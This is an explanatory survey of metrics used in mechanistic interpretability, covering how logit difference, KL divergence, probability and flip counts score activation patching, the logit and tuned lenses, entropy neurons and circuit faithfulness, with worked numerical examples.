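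With the logit difference (LD) between "Paris" and "Rome" as the metric, the usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run, the score is 3/8, or 0.375. The top answer is still "Rome", so counting flipped answers would show no effect from the component. With KL as the metric, the score is how much the patch reduces the divergence from the clean output.

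Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and Heimersheim and Nanda show that this can pick out different components. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in the clean run does nothing, because the other still works. If the answer needs both components, the results are reversed. No metric can correct for this, because the output doesn't change in the uninformative direction.

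### The same contribution from three starting points

Suppose a component always adds 2 to the logit difference $d$ between the right answer and a wrong one, and all other answers have negligible probability. The probability of the right answer is then $1/(1+e^{-d})$. The table shows the component's effect for three starting values of $d$.

| Logit difference | Probability of right answer | Flip? | Rise in probability | Rise in log-probability | KL, before to after (nats) |
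|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 0.02 to 0.12 | no | 0.10 | 1.89 | 0.07 |
| −1 to +1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | yes | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| +3 to +5 | 0.95 to 0.99 | no | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The component contributes the same amount each time, but the starting point differs because it depends on the prompt and on all the other components. A flip count registers an effect in one case out of three.

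The continuous measures all show a change in every row, but most of them credit the component unequally across rows. Probability rises more than ten times as much in the middle row as in the last. With only two answers, that rise equals the total variation, and KL varies almost as widely. Log-probability rises most in the first row and hardly at all in the last. Total variation and KL are still good measures of how much the output changed, and it changed most in the middle row, but they don't measure how much the component contributed.

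*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) gives a real example, although it changed the prompt instead of patching the model. It measured how language models' choices between two people in medical allocation problems change when the prompt adds a fact, such as that Person B is a caregiver. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average shift in probability of the four models, but only 19% of its choices flipped to Person B, compared with 81% for GPT-5-mini. In some conditions, DeepSeek's probability for Person B started so far below 0.5 that even a large increase didn't bring it to 0.5.

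Counting flips can also overstate a component's effect. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined a model that sometimes changed its answer about a medical image when the question was reworded. In one case the answer went from "yes" to "no", with a margin of −0.625. Patching one internal feature (a pattern of activation extracted from the network) raised the margin to 2.0 and restored "yes", but recovered only 28% of the shift. Ten random features recovered 8% on average. The published figures imply a full shift of about 9.4, so recovering 8% would raise the margin by about 0.75, enough to make it positive. A random feature with the average effect would therefore also have restored "yes", and a flip count would not have distinguished it from the feature under study.

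### The argument for logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda's case for metrics that are continuous and roughly linear in logits has four premises:

1. Every component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total.
2. Apart from a rescaling step (layer normalisation), the logit difference is a linear function of that total. A component can therefore easily add 1 to the logit difference, but it can't easily multiply it by 1.5 or add 20 points to a probability.
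3. Most behaviours depend on many components, and usually no single one decides the answer.
4. In exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for the components involved, a metric should give each component partial credit for what it contributes.

A discrete metric doesn't register partial effects, so it can make an important component look irrelevant because its contribution falls short of the threshold, or attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to cross the threshold.

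Heimersheim and Nanda give an example using GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and hardly changes elsewhere. Its probability jumps around layer 17 and then levels off, although the logit difference rises only modestly around that layer. A researcher who looked only at rank would therefore pick out a different layer from one who looked only at probability.

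Measuring partial effects matters even more when a model compensates for damage. In some models, disabling an attention head causes later heads to take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which later heads replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. A head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would then appear to add only 0.6, which a continuous metric can still detect but a flip count could easily miss.

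The weakest premise is linearity. It holds for what a component adds directly to the final total, but a patch also changes the input to every later component, and those may respond non-linearly. Some components, such as neurons that act on entropy, also rescale all the logits together. Heimersheim and Nanda accept that additivity sometimes fails, for example when a component's output depends on the current logit difference, but defend it as an approximation that seems to work well in practice.

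They make an exception for confirming a finished hypothesis, where a researcher patches many components at once to check that the proposed set includes everything the task needs. The expected result is close to a yes or no, and accuracy is arguably the quantity of interest. If the hypothesis is right, all the metrics should agree, so the choice of metric matters less.

### The first systematic comparison

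Zhang and Nanda were the first to test systematically how much such choices affect the findings. One experiment concerned a 2022 claim by Meng and colleagues that models recall facts in their middle MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in".

Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of prompts and patched GPT-2 XL at every token, five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They corrupted each prompt either by swapping the subject for a similar one or by adding random noise to its token embeddings. They divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

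| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subjects are swapped, the last token seems far more important than the middle tokens if measured by probability, but only slightly more important if measured by logit difference. When noise is used instead, the middle tokens seem more important by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda confirmed that the choice of metric affects the results in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

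Probability tends to exaggerate peaks because it rises slowly at first and then steeply as the logit difference increases. Starting from a logit difference of −4, adding 2 raises the probability of the right answer by 0.10, while adding 4 raises it by 0.48, almost five times as much for twice the contribution.

The same effect can hide weak contributions. Nanda suggests in *Attribution Patching* that this is why Meng and colleagues had to patch ten layers at a time to see clear effects. But the layers may also reinforce each other. Zhang and Nanda found, across metrics and types of corruption, that patching several layers together typically produced a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

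Zhang and Nanda's other main experiment used the prompts about John and Mary. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found two attention heads, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping names, they detected both heads using logit difference or KL, but missed 11.10 using probability.

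The reason is that probability can't fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could have an effect below −0.03. The cut-off for detection was −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it missed the cut-off even though it removed nearly three-quarters of the remaining probability. When Zhang and Nanda used noise instead, the starting probability was 0.13 and both heads passed the cut-off. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005 and neither head passed, although logit difference still detected both.

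Avoiding thresholds in the metric isn't enough. Probability is continuous, but it still misses the head because the detection rule is also a threshold, and that rule classified a large proportional effect as undetected.

The results also depended on the type of corruption. On factual recall, noise produced peaks two to five times higher than swapped subjects did. On the name task with noise, head 0.10 looked harmful when measured by probability or KL, although earlier work had shown that it helps. Its effect on logit difference was also negative, but smaller. KL was therefore misleading under an unsuitable corruption, even though it uses the whole distribution.

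Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting the prompt by swapping its subject for another, and measuring a patch's effect by logit difference. A head that raises the logits of all names equally, for instance, doesn't help the model choose between John and Mary, and doesn't change the logit difference. They also consider KL divergence reasonable for finding the components behind a behaviour. They only tested patching from the clean run into the corrupted one, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

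### When damage looks like recovery

Logit difference can rise when a patch only damages the model. In an example from Nanda, the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that sets every logit to zero makes the output useless but brings the difference to zero, halfway between the two runs, so it scores 0.5.

Less extreme patches can have the same problem. Nanda speculates that a model may recognise the Colosseum at an earlier token than the Eiffel Tower. A patch at that earlier token would delete information about the Colosseum and lower the logit of "Rome". This would raise the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" even if the patch added no information about Paris.

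Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately. Log-probability alone is not enough, because lowering the logit of a dominant wrong answer raises the probability of every other token. Nanda suggests comparing "Paris" with a city that neither prompt involves, such as Berlin. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the logit of the right option in a multiple-choice question with the average logit of all four options. This also detects components that lower the logits of the wrong options, which the right option's logit alone would not show.

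*Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models follow conditional rules, counts a flip between two answers only if their combined probability is still at least 0.30 after the patch. This prevents a patch that destroys the output from counting as a flip. The paper also reports the recovered share of the logit difference, which shows partial effects.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes an attempt to change the rhyme that Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, would write at the end of a line. Patching in an activation from a prompt with another rhyme lowered the natural word's logit by 9.72, but the intended word never became the top answer. The natural word had led by about 25 logits. If the intended word's logit didn't change, the patch closed almost 40% of that gap just by lowering the natural word's logit.

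Jacopin concluded that "binary argmax is the wrong metric" and switched to the probability of the intended word. A later experiment raised that probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.48 in the best case. The new metric was an improvement, but it can't account for the whole result, because the later experiment also changed the intervention by suppressing the natural rhyme while adding the new one. On one prompt, suppression made the effect on the model's attention 13 times stronger. One of the earlier methods had also looked weak even on a continuous measure, leaving the probability of the intended rhymes below 0.005.

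A score can also be too high. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) patched an internal state through which all the information relevant to the answer had to pass. Patching the whole state moved the answer by exactly the difference between the two prompts. An optimiser had also trained a single direction within the state to produce the other answer. Patching only that direction moved the answer three times as far, because it left out changes in the rest of the state that moved the answer the opposite way. The excess may reflect how the optimiser chose the direction rather than how the network normally works. Comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state reveals such excesses.

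### Why KL can have a gradient of zero

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component or connection, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each activation $a$, it multiplies the change that a patch would make by the gradient of the metric $M$:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

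For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position.

The method can't use a flip count as $M$ because a tiny change almost never alters the top answer, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. KL is smooth, but it can fail too, as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains. Suppose a researcher uses KL from the clean output as the metric and takes its gradient at the clean run to estimate the effect of corrupting each connection. The two distributions are identical at that point, so KL is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, and every connection gets a score of zero.

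For example, suppose two answers each have a probability of 0.5 and a patch raises the logit difference by 2. The KL from the old distribution to the new one is 0.43 nats, but the gradient at the start predicts no change because the two distributions are identical there. At the corrupted run, where the output already differs from the clean one, the slope of KL is generally not zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) solve the problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* by averaging gradients along a straight line from the corrupted input to the clean one. They usually take five points, the last of which is the clean input. Applying the same rule to the logit difference in the example gives an estimate of 0.36 nats, reasonably close to the true 0.43.

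Averaging can also help with other metrics. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the log-probability of the right answer and notes that a single gradient is unreliable when it is close to zero, for example when the right answer is already nearly certain.

Hanna and colleagues compared both gradient methods with real patches on six tasks in GPT-2 small, and which method looked more accurate depended on how they summarised the errors. The averaged gradients correlated more strongly with the true effects, with correlations always above 0.8, but the single gradients ranked the full set of connections more accurately. Most connections hardly matter to a task, however, and among the 50 or so most important ones the averaged gradients agreed better with the real patches.

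*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes two advantages of combining KL with averaged gradients. Researchers no longer have to choose a separate logit difference for every task, and the search uses the same kind of measure that they usually apply to the finished explanation. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL also picks up changes in the output that are unrelated to the task.

### Results on newer models

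Several studies from 2026 use more than one metric on newer models. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, which is more than four times the size of the largest model Zhang and Nanda tested. They gave the model a trivia question with its own answer and prompted it to describe its confidence in words. They replaced the activations of the answer tokens with averages, so that the model could no longer evaluate the answer, and then restored the original activations at one position at a time.

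They recorded the stated confidence, the logit of the original confidence term minus the average logit of the alternatives, and the flip rate, which is the share of trials in which the first token of the response changed. Restoring the line break after the answer brought partial recovery on all three measures, strongest at layer 25. Restoring the colon just before the response brought nearly complete recovery in later layers. Restoring the token after the line break had no effect. The flip rate therefore led to the same conclusion as the logit difference.

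Averaging over trials may be part of the reason. Each trial either flips or doesn't, but if trials start with different margins, a partial effect flips only some of them, so the flip rate rises gradually as the effect grows. In the earlier example of a component that adds 2, each row had a single starting margin, so there was no averaging to smooth out the threshold.

*Weight Patching* (2026) reports another case in which the choice of measure made little difference. On a task about capital cities, KL over the full vocabulary and the similarity of an internal activation to a reference vector identified nearly the same attention heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

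In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) took activations from runs in which Qwen2.5-0.5B solved arithmetic word problems step by step and patched them into runs in which it answered directly. They used two metrics to answer two questions. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how closely the whole patched output resembles the step-by-step output. A recovery score measures how much the right answer increases relative to its most likely alternative. A patch could improve the resemblance by changing the probabilities of irrelevant tokens without helping the right answer. The most likely alternative can also change from one run to another, so this recovery score is not additive in the way that a difference between two fixed tokens is.

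Patching one head at a time had little effect in this model, but patching a selected group of heads moved the output towards the step-by-step version. Patching random activations into the same heads did not have this effect. Testing heads separately can therefore miss a joint effect, even with a continuous metric.

Answers of several tokens need a further adjustment. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, a metric based on the first token alone can't distinguish 41 from 47. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read values from bar charts, adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate answer, uses the difference between two candidates' totals in place of the logit difference, and calculates the recovered share as before.

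## Changes in confidence that leave the top answer unchanged

Some parts of a language model make its output more or less confident while hardly changing the ranking of the tokens. Top-1 agreement, rank and top-k overlap can't detect this change in confidence because they depend only on the ranking.

### Neurons that act through normalisation

Just before a transformer computes its logits, layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard length. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP layer that act through this step. These "entropy neurons" have unusually large output weights but little direct effect on any logit. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful.

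The unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on the logits through this matrix. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions, so their direct effect is small.

Suppose the residual stream has length 3 and produces logits of 5, 2.5 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. The total length is now 5, so normalisation shrinks the original part to three-fifths of its previous size, and the logits become 3, 1.5 and 0. The top token's probability falls from 0.92 to 0.79 and entropy rises from 0.30 to 0.62 nats, but the tokens' ranking stays the same. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.67 would change the probabilities in the same way.

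The logit difference between the first two tokens also falls, from 2.5 to 1.5, although the neuron adds nothing to either logit directly. Multiplying the neuron's output by the unembedding matrix, a common shortcut for estimating a component's contribution, would therefore give the neuron a score of about zero.

Lowering a model's confidence raises its loss slightly when it is right and reduces its loss a lot when it is wrong. The loss on a token is minus the log of the probability the model gave that token. In the example, the neuron raises the loss from 0.09 to 0.24 if the first token is correct and lowers it from 5.09 to 3.24 if the third is correct. Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in neuron 11.2378 (layer 11, neuron 2378), one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, and describe it as hedging.

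### Testing the mechanism

Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the absolute change in loss. They repeated this with the scaling factor of the final normalisation held at its original value, which left only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. They used 25,600 tokens of web text and compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 random neurons. Holding the factor fixed made a large difference for the entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect, but no significant difference for the random neurons.

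Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. In Llama 2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues also compared each neuron's effect on entropy with how often removing it changed the top token. One group of neurons clearly affected entropy but had little effect on the top token.

The effect was largest in repeated text, where models are usually very confident. When GPT-2 small read the same 100 tokens twice, capping neuron 11.2378 at its average level from the first reading reduced entropy by up to 70%. In natural text with short repeated phrases, the reduction was up to 20%.

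A model can also become less confident by giving more probability to common words. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that move the output towards or away from the token frequencies in the training text. They detected these neurons using the KL divergence between those frequencies and the model's output, since entropy alone doesn't show which tokens gained probability.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) replicated the main result in GPT-2 medium, where removing the three strongest of these neurons changed entropy far more than loss. The study also fine-tuned models to work without layer normalisation, which the neurons act through. These models were overconfident, as expected. But disabling the neurons doesn't fully explain how these models differ from the originals, because the losses still differed by about 2% when ablation made the entropies similar.

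Entropy neurons may not explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons can't account for the difference. But the comparison used only the weights, so the same neuron could still be more active in one model than in the other.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

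A model's confidence also develops from layer to layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

Softmax then gives a full distribution, the one the model would produce if all later layers added nothing.

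The original post displayed GPT-2's intermediate predictions using each layer's top token, the rank at each layer of the token that eventually came first, and the KL divergence from the final distribution to the layer's. It calls the top-token view "a reductive window on the full distributions". The eventual top token usually ranked high by the middle layers, even where it wasn't yet first. In one exception, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. The word ranked poorly until it took first place in the last few layers, so the late change in the top token was not just an effect of looking only at first place.

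The logit lens works badly on some models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers is often just the token the model has read, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Their tuned lens first applies a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, trained separately for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

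Training minimises the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's output.

Belrose and colleagues compared the logit lens and the tuned lens by perplexity and bias. To measure bias, they averaged each token's probability over a large amount of text and calculated the KL divergence between the final layer's averages and the lens's. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much lower bias and perplexity than the logit lens.

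### Dating a decision

The table gives an invented example of a 24-layer model. Every four layers, the probability of the correct token rises by 0.10 and the probability of one other token falls by the same amount.

| Layer | Right token | Rival | Other | Top answer | TV to final | KL from final (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | rival | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | rival | 0.40 | 0.41 |
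| 12 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | rival | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | rival | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | right | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | right | 0 | 0 |

The top answer changes only between layers 16 and 20, but by layer 16 KL divergence has already fallen by 88%. KL overstates the change between layers 4 and 8, where almost half of its fall occurs, even though the right token gains no more probability there than at any other step. Total variation falls by the same amount at every step.

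KL gave nostalgebraist another false impression about timing, that GPT-2 discards its input at once. The divergence measured from the final distribution dropped abruptly after the first layer. Readers pointed out that KL isn't a distance and suggested measuring from the input instead, which made the jump far smaller. KL from the final distribution is enormous at the input because the lens, applied there, gives nearly all the probability to the token just read and almost none to plausible next tokens.

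The choice of date matters for early exit, which saves computation by taking a token from an intermediate layer and skipping the rest. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes between a test that requires an exact match with the full model's token and a looser one that accepts any token in the full model's nucleus. The nucleus is the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, the nucleus at layer 24 contains both the right token and the rival. The rival, which is the top token at layer 4, would therefore fail the exact test and pass the looser one. But layer 4 still wouldn't be a good substitute under sampling, because it would produce the rival 80% of the time instead of 30%.

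### English words in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested whether Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, uses English as an intermediate step when it processes other languages. One task gave the model four foreign words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word to translate, such as the French "fleur". They used the logit lens at every layer to compare the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent, "flower".

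A word can start with several different tokens, so Wendler and colleagues added up the probabilities of all of them: "f", "fl", "flower" and so on, with and without a leading space. Counting only top tokens could miss a word whose probability is split across several tokens. The sum can overstate a word's probability, however, because "f" also begins many unrelated words. Chinese was the cleanest case because they could choose words that are single tokens in both languages.

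In the largest model, which has 80 layers, they found three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Language with more probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

A uniform distribution over the model's 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 15 bits, so in the first phase the lens output is close to uniform. It still has a top token, and a display of top tokens alone would make that token look as meaningful as "flower" does later. The probabilities also rise and fall gradually. The probability of Chinese rises slowly through the middle layers before it overtakes that of English.

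Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers represent concepts, which happen to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The output probabilities alone could not distinguish this explanation from literal translation into English. The team also measured how closely the internal state aligned with the output token vectors, on a scale where 100% is how closely those vectors align with each other. Alignment was around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30%. Much of the state therefore has little to do with the next token, and the lens doesn't show it.

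### Where the measures agree and where they part

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, argue that the second half of a large model mostly refines its prediction of the current token. They applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems and measured each layer's KL divergence from the final output, as well as the overlap between its top five tokens and the final top five. Both measures started moving towards the final output at about the same depth, near the middle, so the choice between them made no difference here. They also tested the effect of skipping layers, which doesn't depend on a lens. Skipping a layer beyond that depth had little effect on the model's processing of later tokens, though it still affected the current prediction.

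*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) measured both top-1 agreement with the final layer and KL in seven families of protein models, which predict amino acids and so have only about 20 main tokens. Top-1 agreement was often fairly high from the start and stayed stable through much of the network, while KL, measured with a tuned lens, fell mainly in the later layers. The fall in KL shows that the later layers were adjusting the probabilities of the alternatives, a change that top-1 agreement largely missed. In the larger ESM2 models, however, top-1 agreement also rose most towards the end.

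However, KL can fall without predictions becoming more useful. Siji and colleagues also used each layer's output to predict the effects of mutations. In the larger ProGen2 models, these predictions improved little after about the first half of the network, although KL was still falling.

Top answers can also exaggerate a difference between layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four language models and concluded that early layers predict common words, which later layers revise. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% at the last layer. About 80% of those first-layer predictions had changed by the last layer.

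But Gupta and colleagues found that the early layers and the final layer gave frequent tokens comparable probability. Both results would hold if the first layer's output were simply the overall frequency of every token. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text, so they would get about a quarter of the probability, and the most frequent one would always be the top token. The early layers may therefore rank common tokens first without any special preference for them, because they have too little information to favour anything else. A "guess" with a probability of a few per cent is also easily replaced, so the high flip rate doesn't imply that later layers overturned confident predictions.

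Gupta and colleagues also recorded the first layer at which the eventual token reached rank 1. On average, words such as "the" reached it at around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. For three-token answers to factual questions, Pythia's first token reached rank 1 at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Using the last time a token reached rank 1 gave similar patterns. The early result for "the" should be interpreted with caution, though, because a layer with little information would also rank "the" first by default.

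### Whether the lens creates the result

A lens performs a calculation that the model doesn't perform at that layer. nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could do exactly what GPT-2 does while rotating its internal vectors at every layer. The logit lens would then produce nonsense, although the network had the same information at the same depth. KL would be large, but only because of the rotation. Barez and colleagues add that the logit lens is correlational, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the tokens that the lens displays.

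The layer at which a model appears to reach its answer can depend on the method used to read it. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) studied TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. A trained probe recovered the answer at layer 5, but the logit lens converged on it only around layer 8.

Reducing the lens output to a yes or no can still miss an answer that another method detects. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) classified steps of written reasoning by whether the model's internal state already pointed to the correct answer. The logit lens and a tuned lens agreed on at least 99.2% of classifications. Patchscopes, which inserts an internal state into another prompt and lets the model continue from there, agreed with the logit lens on only 75.6% of steps at middle depth. In every disagreement there, Patchscopes detected an answer that the logit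 lens missed. The logit lens and the tuned lens share an unembedding matrix, and evidently they can miss the same answers.

Training a lens can correct a mismatch in format but also hide the effect being studied. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason. It is trained to turn every intermediate state into the final prediction, so it could learn to convert an English-like state directly into a Chinese word. KL would then fall earlier, and the English phase would disappear from the results.

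The choice of lens matters more in some cases than in others. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), an exploratory check on 100 prompts found that switching from the logit lens to a tuned lens made little difference to a layer-by-layer result. *LatentLens* (2026) examined how language models represent images and counted how many internal states each lens made interpretable. The tuned lens beat the logit lens in only one of four models, by 1.8 percentage points, and a third method did far better than both.

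A newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, uses the model's own later layers instead of training on their output. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the lens multiplies an intermediate state by the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the final layer, then applies the unembedding matrix. The average covers later positions in the text as well as the current one. A high-ranking token is therefore one the model may use soon, but not necessarily next, so KL from the next-token distribution is a poor way to judge this lens.

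To test their lens, Gupta and colleagues retrained it with updates for the most frequent token cut by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the early layers. They also ran a patching experiment, which needed no lens. While Pythia-6.9B answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from a sentiment task. The model still answered A, B, C or D after a patch in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in a later one. The switch happened close to the depth at which, according to the tuned lens, the valid options had filled the top ranks.

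## Scoring a circuit or a causal explanation as a whole

Patching a single component shows whether it matters to a behaviour. Researchers who have found several that matter often want to claim that together they explain the behaviour. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the part of the model that performs some task. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's output when it runs alone.

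Researchers test a circuit by running the full model and replacing every signal outside the circuit. They can't run the circuit alone because its components take input from the rest of the network. The replacement may be zero, the signal's average over many prompts, or its value on one other prompt (resampling).

### Two scores for a circuit

One common score is the share of the full model's logit difference (LD) that survives:

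$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}}}$$

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, first subtract the logit difference that remains when every signal in the model has been replaced:

$$f = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{empty}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{empty}}}$$

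If the three logit differences are 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 1 for the empty circuit, the circuit recovers 75% by the first formula and 67% by the second.

Both scores can exceed 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m with a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%. A circuit can score above 100% by leaving out components that suppress the right answer, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely. Such a circuit is a less accurate description of the model, even though it performs the task better.

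Mueller and colleagues therefore score two aims separately. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot $f$ against size. The area under the curve measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, so higher is better. The area between the curve and the line $f = 1$ measures how far the method's circuits are from matching the model, so zero is best. Compared with $f = 1$, an $f$ of 1.3 improves the first score but worsens the second.

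The other usual score is KL divergence from the full model's output $p_x$ to the circuit's output $q_x$, averaged over prompts $x$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q_x)$$

It penalises any departure from the model, including an improvement or a change to irrelevant tokens.

Both scores depend heavily on how the researcher replaces the outside signals. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the best-known circuit in a language model, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the prompts about John and Mary. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference when they replaced the outputs of whole components outside the circuit with averages. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the individual connections outside the circuit, which is closer to what the original hypothesis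 describes, the median recovery rose well above 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than averages did.

Miller and colleagues also showed that the correct circuit can depend on what replaces a connection's signal. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Resampling the signal preserves this information, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. Setting the signal to zero erases the information, so the circuit must then include the connection. Three automatic discovery methods had seemed to fail on this model and a similar one, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once Miller's team used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to search for it.

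### Errors that cancel

A circuit's average logit difference can match the model's even if it matches on no single prompt. Here is an invented case with two prompts and only two possible answers:

| Prompt | LD, full model | LD, circuit | Share recovered | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 175% | 0.04 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.14 |

The circuit is far too weak on one prompt and far too strong on the other, but these errors cancel, so the average score is perfect. Top-1 agreement is also perfect, because the circuit and the model both rank the right answer first on both prompts. Only KL shows an error. It can't be negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel, and the average is zero only if the circuit matches the model's distribution on every prompt.

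The average absolute error in logit difference, which would be 3 here, also reveals the mismatch, so the whole distribution isn't needed to detect it. The cancellation comes from averaging errors with opposite signs. The absolute value in the second MIB score prevents cancellation between circuits of different sizes, but errors on different prompts can still cancel if the researcher averages the logit differences before calculating $f$.

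Averaging the percentages instead of the logit differences creates a different problem. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 5 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit has 4 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 5/5.1, or 98%. The separate ratios are 80% and 1,000%, which average 540%. The second prompt dominates this average because the full model barely distinguished the two names there.

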